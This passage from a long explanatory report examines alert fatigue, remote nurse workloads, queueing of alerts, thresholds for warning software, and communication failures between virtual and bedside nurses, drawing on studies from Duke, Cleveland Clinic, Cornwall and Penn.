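Overload is a simpler cause, because each alert takes time to review. When alerts arrive faster than the nurse can clear them, the later ones wait, even if she trusts every one. Mr Hale's alert waited eight minutes below several others, and four earlier alerts at two minutes each would account for the whole delay. If the nurse works faster to keep up, she may read less of each record and dismiss a patient she would otherwise have recognised as ill.

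In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues tried to determine whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they have learned to disregard them. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians who received drug alerts and reminders on screen. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients the clinicians saw made no difference. Their acceptance of newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, as one would expect it to if exposure alone wore them down.

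The problem in those clinics seems to have been clutter around each decision rather than a busy day. A clinician with a patient in front of her is in a different position from a remote nurse with a queue of patients she doesn't know, but the finding about repeated alerts is relevant to both. Repeats take up time and rarely add much, but hiding them is risky because a repeat may come just before the patient gets worse, as Tuttle and colleagues found with sepsis alerts.

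Reducing overload requires fewer alerts, fewer patients per nurse or extra help at busy times, because training can make a nurse faster at reviewing records only up to a point.

### Why Cornwall stopped continuous monitoring

Alarms can overwhelm staff even when staff ignore none of them. Cornwall, in south-west England, runs virtual wards for people at home with lung disease or frailty. Patients used to put on measuring devices at agreed times. In August 2023 the service began a pilot in which patients wore a device, such as an arm cuff, that sent readings continuously. It abandoned the pilot within weeks. Lyndon, Viney and Slade (2025) interviewed 16 clinicians and 14 patients about what had happened for *A service evaluation of virtual wards in Cornwall, UK*.

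Too many alarms were part of the problem, but the stated reason for not keeping the new equipment was that its continuous readings did not fit NEWS2, the score staff used to decide when a patient needed more help. One clinician said the same patient could score nine on the continuous system and six on a spot check. The service could have kept the equipment only by giving up NEWS2, and it considered that unsafe.

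Alarms kept coming from eight in the morning until six in the evening, and staff felt obliged to act on each one. One clinician described watching a patient's oxygen saturation fall minute by minute and imagining the worst. Such patients were often on the toilet when staff rang them. Another clinician recalled readings that arrived 15 minutes late and showed a saturation of 87% for someone who looked pink and was not short of breath.

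The staff were overloaded and anxious, but they had not learned to ignore the alarms. If the pilot had gone on, they might have started to, or they might have learned to interpret them. Several complained that nobody had trained them to interpret continuous data, and one thought that more time would have led to a different result. Some senior nurses liked the system because they could see the whole ward on one screen. Lyndon and colleagues evaluated a short pilot through interviews, so they can't say how many alarms were false or whether any patient came to harm.

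### Long watches, rare emergencies and quiet software

Attention also fades when very little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem because radar operators were missing submarines. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists still disagree about whether the cause is boredom or the effort of concentrating for so long.

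This decline should affect monitor watchers, and staff who watch video for falls, more than a nurse who reviews alerts, since each new alert draws her back to the screen. It is not the main problem for a nurse who gets an alert every three minutes, but on a quiet night she may wait an hour between alerts, and stricter filtering would lengthen the wait. Breaks, shorter stretches at the screen and a change of task are the obvious remedies. The second Philadelphia study does not show how much they would help, because a nurse who has been working for many hours may be slower simply because she is tired.

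People also tend to miss things they rarely find, even when they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find a target stop searching sooner. A virtual nurse whose alerts are right one time in 20 may similarly close a record after finding one harmless explanation. For example, she may attribute a pulse of 112 after an operation to pain without checking the white cell count. Airport security staff face the same problem, so their employers insert images of weapons into the X-ray queue to keep targets from becoming too rare. A hospital could put test cases among its alerts, but this would add to the nurse's workload.

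A nurse can also trust the software too much when it sends no alert. When a system has been reliable for a long time, people check less for themselves, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants who had other tasks to do were worse at spotting failures of an automatic monitoring system when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. A nurse could therefore be too sceptical of the alerts she gets and still assume too readily that patients without alerts are well. Fewer false alerts would help reduce her scepticism but might make her more complacent, so she also needs to check patients in a way that doesn't depend on the software, such as regular rounds on those without alerts.

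### A warning score that nurses ignored at Duke

Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina built the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) into the electronic record and used it to alert the ward. In *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert*, Bedoya, Clement and colleagues (2019) compared 42,402 patients from the year before the launch with 42,920 from a year after it, at one large teaching hospital and one community hospital.

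After adjustment, the rate of intensive care transfer or death was 6% lower at the teaching hospital and 10% lower at the community hospital, but both differences were within the range of chance. The teaching hospital's data are consistent with anything from a 16% fall to a 5% rise, so they don't rule out a modest benefit. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, the effect of the score also can't be separated from other changes in those years.

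The alert fired 175,357 times. If all of these fell in the year after the launch, that is about 480 a day, or four per patient. An intensive care transfer or death followed within 12 hours of 7.4% of alerts at the community hospital and 2.2%, or about one in 45, at the teaching hospital. Bedoya and colleagues report that frontline nurses generally ignored the score, and they attribute the lack of any effect on patients to this and to the score's poor performance. The score predicted better when they refitted it to Duke's own data.

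Duke's innovation institute, DIHI, says NEWS caused significant alarm fatigue. That may be true, but the published result would look the same if the nurses had decided in the first week that the alert was useless and been mostly right. The alert also often repeats what the bedside nurse already knows, because NEWS is calculated from vital signs that ward staff have just measured. A virtual nurse hasn't seen the patient, so the same alert may well give her new information, and she might not ignore it as readily.

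Nurses elsewhere made similar complaints in *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events*, for which Braun, Singh and colleagues interviewed nurses a year after their hospital introduced such a system. According to AHRQ PSNet, the nurses faulted the timing and accuracy of the alerts, the interruptions, and the lack of anything to do in response. Some liked having the system as a safety net even though it rarely or never changed their decisions, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, and many thought the money would have been better spent on more staff.

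Duke's failure to improve outcomes is not unusual either. A 2021 Cochrane review, cited in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, concluded that early warning and rapid response systems may make little or no difference to hospital deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* also reports that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear benefit from early warning scores. Nurses ignoring alerts can't fully explain these results, because a score that identifies only patients whom staff are already treating would also fail to improve outcomes.

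Duke has since replaced the approach. Since May 2025, a machine-learning model at its main hospital has paged the charge nurse of the rapid response service. After paging about a patient, it sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. DIHI reports 8.7 pages a day, though its total of 3,966 by mid-April 2026 works out closer to 12. Both figures are far below 480, but the comparison overstates the reduction because the new model covers only step-down units, which treat patients between ward and intensive care. DIHI has not yet published the model's effect on patients.

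### How researchers measure fatigue

The easiest way to find out whether nurses are tired of alerts is to ask them, and interviews can uncover causes that logs don't record, such as Cornwall's missing training. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) is one qualitative study of the subject. But people are poor judges of their own response times. A nurse may feel worn out and still answer every alert promptly, or may stop noticing alerts and report no problem.

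Response time is a more objective measure, provided that the right event is timed. In *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026) cite a median of more than 100 minutes before staff acknowledged alerts from continuous monitoring on surgical wards. The figure comes from earlier work, and they don't explain how it was measured. Their own experiments used simulated patients and no nurses. If acknowledging an alert means pressing a button, a nurse who went straight to the patient may press it an hour later. The Philadelphia cameras avoided this problem by timing the nurse's arrival. Subaharan and colleagues also cite ward systems that produced only 0.4 alerts per clinician per shift, where clinical action followed 88% of the accurate alerts. That fits the idea that staff respond when alerts are few, though the 88% figure excludes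 inaccurate alerts.

The override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss without acting, is easy to calculate from a computer log, but it doesn't show whether staff dismissed the right alerts. Doctors typically override more than 90% of warnings about drug interactions, and many of those overrides are appropriate. In the earlier hypothetical hospital with the low threshold, the software sends 134 alerts, of which 16 concern patients who will deteriorate. A nurse who acts on exactly those 16 and dismisses the rest has an override rate of 88%. A nurse who acts on 16 alerts picked at random has the same rate but reaches only about two of the patients who need help. Researchers who study drug warnings therefore write criteria for an appropriate override and check the dismissed warnings against them. The equivalent for deterioration alerts is to find out what happened to the patients whose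 alerts the nurse dismissed.

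## How many patients one remote nurse can watch

A virtual nurse with too many patients may open an alert too late or dismiss it too quickly. The obvious safeguard is to limit the number of patients per nurse. Remote monitoring centres use such limits, ranging from 16 patients per watcher to around 100, but few are based on research. The best-known test is a laboratory trial of people watching heart rhythms, and later writers drew a broader rule of thumb from it than its result supports.

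### One cardiac arrest, five patient loads

Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, randomly assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed heart traces recorded from real patients, plus one simulated patient. Participants documented events and reported them by telephone, much as they would at work. The researchers timed how long each participant took to report that the simulated patient had gone into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood.

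Segall and colleagues found that response times rose with the number of patients. Participants with 48 patients missed the study's goal of reporting the arrest in under 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any other load. Recognition of less critical events also worsened as the load increased.

*Monitor Watchers and Alarm Fatigue* (Ruppel and Funk, 2017) and the US government's patient safety site PSNet both cite the trial as showing that watching more than 40 patients significantly delays recognition of serious arrhythmias. That is a reasonable reading of the 20-second result, but it doesn't show that 40 is a safe load. Nobody in the trial watched between 41 and 47 patients, and performance declined as the load rose, with no sign of a safe plateau below 40. With 42 people split across five loads, each group also had only eight or nine people, and each person faced a single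 cardiac arrest, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference between 32 patients and 40.

The participants probably performed better in the laboratory than they would on a real shift. They worked for four hours, whereas many monitor watchers work for 12, and Ruppel and Funk knew of no research on how alert watchers stay over a shift that long. Every session also included a cardiac arrest, which watchers normally see far less often, and people tend to miss things they rarely find.

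The trial is less informative about a virtual nurse who reviews alerts. Ventricular fibrillation is easy to recognize once someone looks at it, so the task was mainly to notice it and make a phone call. The virtual nurse has already been alerted and has to decide whether, for example, a pulse of 112 means pain or an infection. That would probably take more than 20 seconds, which is barely enough time to open the record.

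Each extra patient in the trial added both a trace to watch and more events to report, so the result doesn't show the effect of each separately. For a nurse who looks only at flagged patients, the number of traces hardly matters, because a patient without an alert takes up none of her time.

### Ratios in practice and in law

One monitor watcher may cover 16 to 72 patients, according to Duke University's registration of the study *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*. *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (Funk, Ruppel and colleagues, 2016) reports an even wider range from a survey of 413 people, almost all of them nurses, 249 of whom said their hospital had monitor watchers. The watchers covered an average of 29 patients, with individual answers from 4 to 80. The maximum a watcher might have to cover averaged 38 and ranged from 8 to 100.

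These averages are rough, since more than 100 of the 249 respondents left each question blank and most of those who answered were describing someone else's job. About a fifth of the watchers doubled as unit clerks, so watching 30 patients could be much more work for one person than for another. Hospitals seem to have done little to check their own numbers. Of the respondents who knew whether their hospital had analysed the effect of using monitor watchers, 75% said it had not, though some of them worked in hospitals that had no monitor watchers.

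Published recommendations for tele-ICUs are 30 to 40 patients per nurse. *Workflow in intensive care unit remote monitoring* (Tang, Weavind and colleagues, 2007) describes a centre on the US Gulf Coast where four nurses covered 132 beds, or 33 each. A researcher sat behind seven of the centre's nurses for a total of 39 hours and recorded what they did. The nurses spent 46% of their time monitoring patients and 30% maintaining health records, which included copying notes from the bedside system into their own.

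The nurse spent most of the monitoring time on particular patients who needed attention. Rounds, in which the nurse checked everyone in turn, took up about 30%, or roughly eight minutes an hour. Divided among 33 patients, that is about 15 seconds each an hour, which may be all the attention a patient gets unless something prompts the nurse to look.

In Cleveland Clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, Daniel Cantillon, who directs the clinic's off-site telemetry unit, says that about a dozen technicians cover 1,100 to 1,200 patients. That is between 90 and 100 patients each, about twice the highest load in the laboratory trial.

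The technicians can watch this many patients because they focus on the ones an algorithm flags. The algorithm combines the reason for monitoring, changes from the patient's own recent vital signs, and device alarms, which the clinic has weighted by how much they usually matter. When the total crosses a threshold, the patient's tile on the screen turns red and the technician opens the record. This is close to what a virtual nurse does, although the technicians are not nurses and the patients wear heart monitors.

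Cantillon says that a third to a half of red tiles lead the bedside team to act, and that the unit identifies about 80% of deteriorating patients beforehand. Ruppel and Funk cite a similar published figure from the unit, whose technicians missed about 18% of patients who had detectable changes in heart rate or rhythm during the hour before an emergency call. Nobody has reported how many the same technicians would miss with 50 patients each, so it is unclear whether their workload caused the misses.

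Figures for services that review deterioration alerts are harder to compare. UCHealth's programme follows 2,000 or more patients a day, but this is a total for the whole service, and working out how many patients each nurse supervises requires knowing how many nurses are on duty.

Except for those from the laboratory trial, these numbers come from hospital practice or expert recommendations, not from counting how many patients nurses missed at different workloads.

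Staffing laws offer little guidance on how many patients a remote nurse can watch, because legislators wrote them for bedside care. California's rules, the best known in the United States, allow a nurse at most five patients on a general medical-surgical ward and two in intensive care. They count only nurses who are giving direct care. A nurse reviewing alerts from a remote desk probably isn't counted, so a hospital could not use her to justify giving each bedside nurse a sixth patient. This protects bedside staffing and agrees with the American Nurses Association's position on staffing ratios, but it doesn't limit how many patients the remote nurse covers. Segall and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no professional guideline gave a safe number of patients per telemetry watcher.

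### Alerts per hour and minutes per alert

For a nurse who works through a list of alerts, the delay depends on how often alerts arrive and how long each one takes to review. The number of patients matters only because more patients produce more alerts.

Suppose each patient sets off 0.05 alerts an hour, or a little over one a day, at random times. The nurse needs six minutes on average to review an alert, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and she takes them in order of arrival. (Formally, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution.) Queueing theory then gives the average time an alert waits before she opens it:

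mean wait = mean review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of the nurse's time spent on reviews. With 100 patients, she gets five alerts an hour, which keep her busy half the time, and the mean wait is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 6 minutes. With 180 patients, 80% more, she gets nine alerts an hour, which keep her busy 90% of the time, and the mean wait is 6 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 54 minutes, nine times as long.

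| Patients (invented example) | Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Alerts waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 30% | 3 min | 1% |
| 100 | 5 | 50% | 6 min | 4% |
| 140 | 7 | 70% | 14 min | 16% |
| 160 | 8 | 80% | 24 min | 29% |
| 180 | 9 | 90% | 54 min | 55% |
| 190 | 9.5 | 95% | 114 min | 74% |

Waits grow this fast because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes three come within a few minutes, and the nurse needs spare time afterwards to catch up. With 100 patients she has 30 minutes of every hour free for this, with 180 she has six, and with 200 she has none, so the backlog keeps growing. The waits are long-run averages, so they will be shorter in the first few hours of a shift if the nurse starts without a backlog.

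When a nurse is near capacity, small changes in review time have large effects on the wait. If a clearer display cut the average review from six minutes to four, the mean wait for the nurse with 180 patients would fall from 54 minutes to six. If reviews took just 30 seconds longer, the mean wait would eventually exceed four hours. Home monitoring may be especially vulnerable to this, since the nurse often has to telephone the patient, who may not answer, before she can finish a review.

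The calculation also assumes that the nurse does nothing else. Tang and colleagues counted 7.5 interruptions an hour, averaging 45 seconds each, or almost six minutes in total. These interruptions would take up nearly all the spare time of a nurse with 180 patients. If record-keeping and other duties left only 46% of her time for monitoring, she could complete fewer than five six-minute reviews an hour, which is too few for even 100 patients.

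Nurses can respond to alerts sooner if they share a patient list. If two nurses with 180 patients each combined their lists and whoever was free took the next alert, the mean wait would fall from 54 minutes to about 26 without changing the supervision ratio.

Alert rates differ so much that the number of patients one nurse can watch at one hospital is a poor guide for another. The mattress sensors in Bengaluru produced about 15 alerts per patient per day, so eight patients would produce about five an hour. The software at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so it would take about 4,200 patients to produce five an hour. However, a sensor alert may need only a glance, whereas a remote nurse at Kaiser has to review the patient's whole record.

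Cleveland Clinic's unit falls between the two. The clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* reports that the unit sent the wards 410,534 notifications in its first 13 months, or about 43 an hour. If the unit then had about as many patients and technicians as Cantillon later described, the hourly rate was about 0.04 notifications per patient and three or four per technician. The technicians must also have opened records that led to no notification, so their full workload was higher.

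Even within one hospital, nurses watching the same number of patients can have different workloads. Patients on the Arizona wards averaged 96 alarms of all kinds a day, but the median was only 34.2, according to AAMI's *Alarms Research*. Thirty patients picked at random would set off about 2,900 alarms a day on average, but roughly one such group in six would set off more than 3,500.

Risk also varies between patients. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* reports that an emergency team call followed 3.7% of 72,199 telemetry orders at Cleveland Clinic, but only 1.3% of those for patients recovering from heart surgery. Dividing patients among nurses by expected alerts and risk will share the work more fairly than giving every nurse the same number of beds.

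### Reviewing the highest scores first

Most software can sort the list so that the nurse opens the most worrying alert first. In the invented example with 180 patients, suppose the software marks one alert in ten as urgent, and the nurse takes those first whenever she finishes a review. Urgent alerts would wait six minutes on average and the others 59 minutes. The average over all alerts would still be 54 minutes.

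This trade-off is worthwhile if the urgent tenth includes most of the patients in danger. But the sorting uses the same score that produced the alert, so it repeats that score's mistakes. Mr Hale's score is only a little above the threshold, so he would be in the slower group and might wait an hour.

Sorting alerts by urgency can also hide a shortage of staff. With 210 patients, the nurse would get 10.5 alerts an hour and could review only ten. Urgent alerts would still get a quick response, but low-priority alerts would pile up all night. To notice the shortage, a manager would need to check how long low-priority alerts wait and how many are still unopened at the end of the shift, because response times for urgent alerts would look normal.

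### Matching the threshold to the staff

A hospital that can't add nurses can still change how many patients the software flags by moving the alert threshold. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically where to set the threshold to help as many people in need as possible when staff can help only a limited number. In the paper's model, software scores everyone and flags those above the threshold. Flagged people are more likely to get attention but aren't certain to, and some unflagged people get it too. If more people seek help than the staff can handle, the model picks at random who gets it.

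In their example, the software perfectly ranks 100 people whose need is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A flagged person has a 60% chance of asking for help, and an unflagged person has a 10% chance. Flagging the top 40 therefore produces, on average, 24 requests from flagged people and 6 from the others, 30 in all.

If the service has 40 places, ten go unused, so the hospital should flag the top 60 to fill them. If it has only ten places, 30 people compete for them, and some who need little help take places from those who need more. Flagging only the top 30 is then the best choice. It still produces 25 requests, but a slightly higher share comes from people in greater need.

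In this example, leaving staff idle while sick people sit just below the threshold does much more harm than flagging somewhat too many people. When there are 40 places, the combined need of everyone who gets one is 26 with the wider threshold and 21 with the narrower one. When there are ten places, it is 7.0 with the wider threshold and 7.1 with the narrower one.

Chan and colleagues also show why the model with the higher AUC is not always the better choice. AUC covers every possible alert threshold, but a hospital uses only a few of them. If its nurses can open 40 alerts a shift, the better model is the one that puts more deteriorating patients among the 40 highest scores. A model that ranks the middle of the list well may have a higher AUC and still put fewer of these patients at the top. Chan and colleagues propose operational AUC, which counts only the thresholds a service would use,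 given its capacity and how often people act on an alert.

In a simulation based on data from a sepsis warning system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, staff reached up to 40% fewer patients with sepsis under commonly used thresholds than under the best threshold. A model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8%, even with each at its own best threshold.

Both figures are maximums from a simulation, and no hospital has shown that its patients did better after switching. The model also assumes that staff choose among requests at random, which doesn't fit a nurse who starts with the highest scores. Chan and colleagues report that their method of setting the threshold still worked well in versions where staff favour high scores. The model covers only a single moment, which is a more serious limitation for virtual nursing. It treats a patient as either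 getting help or not, and leaves out the harm of getting it an hour late.

A hospital can still apply the basic idea without the mathematics. It can work out how many alerts its nurses can review promptly in a shift, then use past records to count how many deteriorating patients each candidate model would have flagged within that number of alerts. It should repeat this when staffing changes, because two nurses may be unable to keep up with the alerts from a threshold set for three.

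### When several patients get worse at once

The queue calculation assumes that alerts arrive independently, but on wards they often come in groups. A nursing assistant may take readings from 12 patients during a round and enter them all together. If six alerts appear at once and each takes six minutes to handle, the last will wait half an hour even if the nurse was free when they arrived.

Reviewing a patient who really is deteriorating also takes longer than average. The nurse may have to telephone the ward, wait for an answer and stay on camera until help comes. Suppose this takes 20 minutes. With 100 patients, one or two more alerts will arrive in that time, and she will need about another 20 minutes to catch up. With 180 patients, three will arrive, but she can review only one more alert an hour than she receives, so reviews of other patients will run late for about another three hours.

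One patient's emergency may also put other patients on the same ward at risk. Samuel Volchenboum and colleagues at the University of Chicago examined this in a study of nearly 84,000 adults admitted between 2009 and 2013, published in JAMA in December 2016 and described in UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect*. About 5% of the patients went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. The 13 wards had rapid response teams and about four patients per nurse, according to RT Magazine.

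In the six hours after one patient's emergency, the odds that another patient on the ward would have one rose by about 18%. After two emergencies within six hours, the risk of a further one rose by about 53%. Other patients also went home later.

The extra risk to any one patient was small. If 0.5% of patients would normally have an emergency in a given six hours, an 18% increase would bring that to about 0.6%. The Hospitalist reports that overall mortality did not differ between patients exposed to a neighbour's emergency and those who were not. UChicago Medicine says the risks were a little higher when the first emergency happened at night, while The Hospitalist says the increase at night was not statistically significant. Both can be true if too few emergencies happened at night for a precise estimate.

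Volchenboum suggested that doctors and nurses might have been temporarily diverted to the first patient, but the study did not establish this. Some wards may have had sicker patients that day. A doctor who came for one emergency may also have noticed that the patient in the next bed looked unwell and sent him to intensive care sooner. That transfer would count as a second emergency in the data, although it may have helped the patient.

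If diversion is the cause, remote nurses could help, because they don't have to leave their desks when someone collapses. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* recommends naming a person to watch the remaining patients while others attend to an emergency, and a virtual nurse is an obvious choice. But she may have raised the alarm herself and still be on the phone about the first patient, with alerts from several other wards waiting. She can watch the other patients on that ward only if a colleague takes over her patients elsewhere.

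## What happens after the remote nurse contacts the ward

A virtual nurse who recognises that a patient is deteriorating still has to get someone to the bedside, and the patient does not benefit from the alert until that person arrives. In the invented case of Mr Hale, someone reached him 12 minutes after the nurse opened the alert.

### A call left on hold

*What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) discusses the death of a 78-year-old woman with dementia and heart failure who had come to hospital with an infection. A technician in another part of the hospital was watching her heart rhythm by telemetry. He saw her heart slowing and phoned the unit. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so someone put him on hold. While he waited, he watched her heart slow further and then stop. He called again, but nobody answered. He wondered whether staff were already with her or whether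 the flat trace was false.

By then her nurse had gone in to take the morning vital signs, six hours after the first assessment, and found her without a pulse. Staff tried to resuscitate her for about 20 minutes. She was very ill and might have died anyway, but the technician had noticed the problem several minutes before anyone on the unit did, and those minutes were lost on the telephone. He also could not check his guess that help had arrived, whereas a virtual nurse with a camera in the room could have looked.

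Nobody knows how often this happens. Sandau and Funk report that the Joint Commission was not collecting data on telemetry errors in late 2018. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites an analysis of monitoring incidents by Kukielka and colleagues, in which nearly all the events that led to death or severe temporary harm involved failures by people or procedures, not by the monitor. However, incident reports depend on what staff notice, and an unanswered call is easier to notice than a monitor's failure to detect something.

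### Reaching someone who can act

Remote watchers contact the ward by pager, overhead speaker, landline, mobile phone or wearable voice badge, according to the registration of Duke's telemetry study on MedPath, a clinical trials database. Some hospitals also send the ward nurse an automatic phone message, while in others the nurse hears nothing unless the watcher calls.

When remote staff call the landline at the nurses' station, the nurse is often in a patient's room. They can call her mobile phone instead, but they need the right number, and the nurse assigned to a patient changes with every shift. Sandau and Funk report that Cleveland Clinic's remote unit used a telephone system with continuously updated nurse assignments, direct mobile phones for the nurses and a separate crisis phone for emergencies. Voice badges are quicker to answer but can distract nurses and patients, so Sandau and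 Funk suggest reserving them for certain life-threatening heart rhythms or when nobody answers the phone.

The call also has to give the bedside nurse a reason to leave what she is doing. If she hears only that Mr Hale has set off an alert, she may discount it because the last three alerts were false alarms. It would help more to tell her how his pulse and white cell count have changed, how he looks on camera, and that he needs someone to examine him within five minutes. She may also know something not yet in the record, such as that the surgeon has just seen him.

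Staff may fail to respond to an alarm when no one calls them about it. *Protocol for a new method to measure physiologic monitor alarm responsiveness* (Luo, McLoone and colleagues, 2020) cites a simulation in an emergency department where staff responded to only one of 20 life-threatening alarms.

If the bedside nurse can't come, the virtual nurse needs the authority to call someone else. UCHealth's remote team has this authority after repeated warning signs, and Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses follow a set calling procedure. At Cleveland Clinic, technicians usually phone the bedside team but occasionally use their discretion to call the emergency team directly. Discretion works well when technicians are sure of what they have seen, but the technician who was left on hold had doubts. A rule to call the emergency team after, say, one minute without an answer would have spared him the decision.

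Adding more telephone numbers helps less if they all ring on the same ward, because one emergency can keep everyone there from answering. If the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the unit desk each missed one call in five, independently of each other, all three would miss the same emergency only once in 125 times. A cardiac arrest in the next room can occupy all of them at once, which makes a complete miss more likely than that. At least one backup number should therefore ring somewhere off the ward.

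In home care, it can be harder for nurses to reach someone with the authority to act. *Implementation of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring System in Home Care Nursing*, a small feasibility study, describes patients who regularly set off alerts because their alert limits were wrong. The nurses needed the responsible physician to change the limits or decide on treatment, but he was not always in the office and they could not reach him by phone. Only two nurses gave interviews, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It does show that nurses who can't reach a doctor can be left with repeated useless alerts, as well as without help for a sick patient.

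Things can still go wrong once staff reach the bed. *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports on 36 simulations on the wards of four hospitals, which exposed 30 faults, half of which delayed treatment. In one example, the emergency alert system did not work and staff had to leave the patient's room to fetch colleagues. A virtual nurse who stays on camera could call those colleagues instead.

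### Staged emergencies in working hospitals

Segall's group, which ran the laboratory trial of patient loads, also ran unannounced cardiac arrest simulations at two working hospitals and timed both the monitor watchers and the ward staff (Segall, Franklin and Wright, 2018, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Simulations for Comparing Remote Telemetry Monitoring Systems*). Responses were faster at the hospital where watchers had a more direct way to contact the patient's nurse.

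A larger study, *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (Segall, Joines and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict this. It covered two units in each of three hospitals, with 62 simulations to time the monitor watchers and 128 to time the response on the units. Responses were faster where the watcher told an intermediary, who passed the message to the nurse, than where the watcher contacted the nurse directly.

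An extra person in the chain can add delay, as happened at Mount Sinai, where virtual nurses had to reach doctors through a bedside nurse who had her own patients to look after. An intermediary at the unit desk may be able to answer at once and see which nurse is free, while a nurse who is helping a patient out of bed can't pick up the phone. The intermediary may also have had nothing to do with the result. The hospitals differed in many ways, and the researchers in both papers acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of the communication method.

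The 2022 study's finding on distance calls for the same caution. Units with an on-site monitoring station responded faster than units with a remote one. According to Duke University's presentation of the project, the station was off the unit at Duke's main hospital and on the unit at the hospitals in Raleigh and Boise. If the comparison comes from these three sites, only one hospital had remote monitoring, and anything else that slowed responses there would look like an effect of distance.

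The finding most relevant to virtual nursing is from Segall and colleagues, who found that the busier the nurses receiving calls felt, the longer they took to respond, while their experience made no difference. Nurses' own ratings of their workload are imprecise, but the result is consistent with the second video study from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), in which nurses answered alarms faster when they had only one patient.

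The nurses at CHOP nevertheless answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. Such alarms were rare, but the quick responses suggest that nurses can drop what they are doing if they have good reason to think a child is in danger. Mr Hale's condition gives them less reason to hurry. A nurse will run to a patient whose heart has stopped, but may finish giving a medication before responding to a pulse of 112. The simulations all involved dangerous heart rhythms, so they probably understate how long a busy ward takes to respond to a slower decline.

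### What bedside nurses report

For the Penn survey, Muir and colleagues questioned 880 bedside nurses at 418 hospitals in ten states between December 2023 and March 2024. They published the results in December 2025. Of those who answered, 57% said that virtual nurses did not reduce their workload, including 10% who said it had increased. The other 43% said it had fallen, but only 8% of all respondents said it had fallen by a lot.

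Opinions on quality were somewhat better. Just over half of respondents (53%) said virtual nurses improved care, though only 11% said they improved it a lot. The other 47% saw no improvement, including 4% who said care had become worse.

Bedside nurses know how often a remote colleague interrupts them and whether she saves them time, so the workload figures deserve considerable weight. They know much less about missed deterioration. They can't report an alert that a virtual nurse dismissed without telling them, and if a patient recovers after an early warning call, they can't be sure what would have happened without it. The survey also combined several kinds of work, and its list of services did not include reviewing deterioration alerts. A nurse who likes having someone else do the admission paperwork would count in favour of virtual nursing even if she had never received a call about a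 deteriorating patient.

In the written comments from 786 nurses, some felt that the remote nurse called too much. One complained of someone "calling me 50 times", and another said that some virtual nurses call whenever a patient moves. Other nurses complained that remote staff called too late or did not call at all when something was wrong.

Like the software, the virtual nurse needs a threshold for raising a concern. If she calls about every doubtful patient, the ward staff will learn that her calls usually don't matter, and if she waits until she is certain, she will sometimes be late. If her calls replace many of the alerts that went to the bedside nurse's phone, a hospital that counts only those alerts could wrongly conclude that remote review has ended alert fatigue.

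Muir told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, that virtual nurses' calls had sometimes pulled bedside nurses away from patients over concerns they had already dealt with. Other bedside nurses had to correct records because the virtual nurse did not know the patient's history. Bedside nurses also described repeating lessons that a virtual nurse had already given, and spending longer explaining a request than it would have taken to do the job themselves.

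Calls from the ward to the remote observer can also fail. One nurse on a step-down or similar unit wrote that staff ask the observer for privacy before giving personal care, as their rules require, and frequently get no reply. She took this as a sign that nobody was watching closely. But another nurse said that virtual nurses had caught bedside errors such as wrong infusion rates. Comments like these show that remote staff sometimes leave calls unanswered and sometimes catch errors, but not how often they do either.

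### The dispute over staffing

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Virtual nursing programs get mixed reviews in Penn Nursing study*, hospital administrators say that virtual nursing programmes can relieve staff of paperwork, give patients extra oversight and speed up the response to emergencies. Virtua Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses virtual nurses in intensive care to look for early signs of deterioration. It recruits them from its veteran bedside nurses, which one executive describes as a way to retain experienced staff. This is a benefit if those nurses would otherwise have left, but the ward loses any who would have stayed at the bedside.

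Critics see virtual nursing as a substitute for staff on the ward. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, begins with a fictional nurse called Susan. She has just stepped into one patient's room when a virtual nurse tells her to check on another patient, who may fall. Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location.

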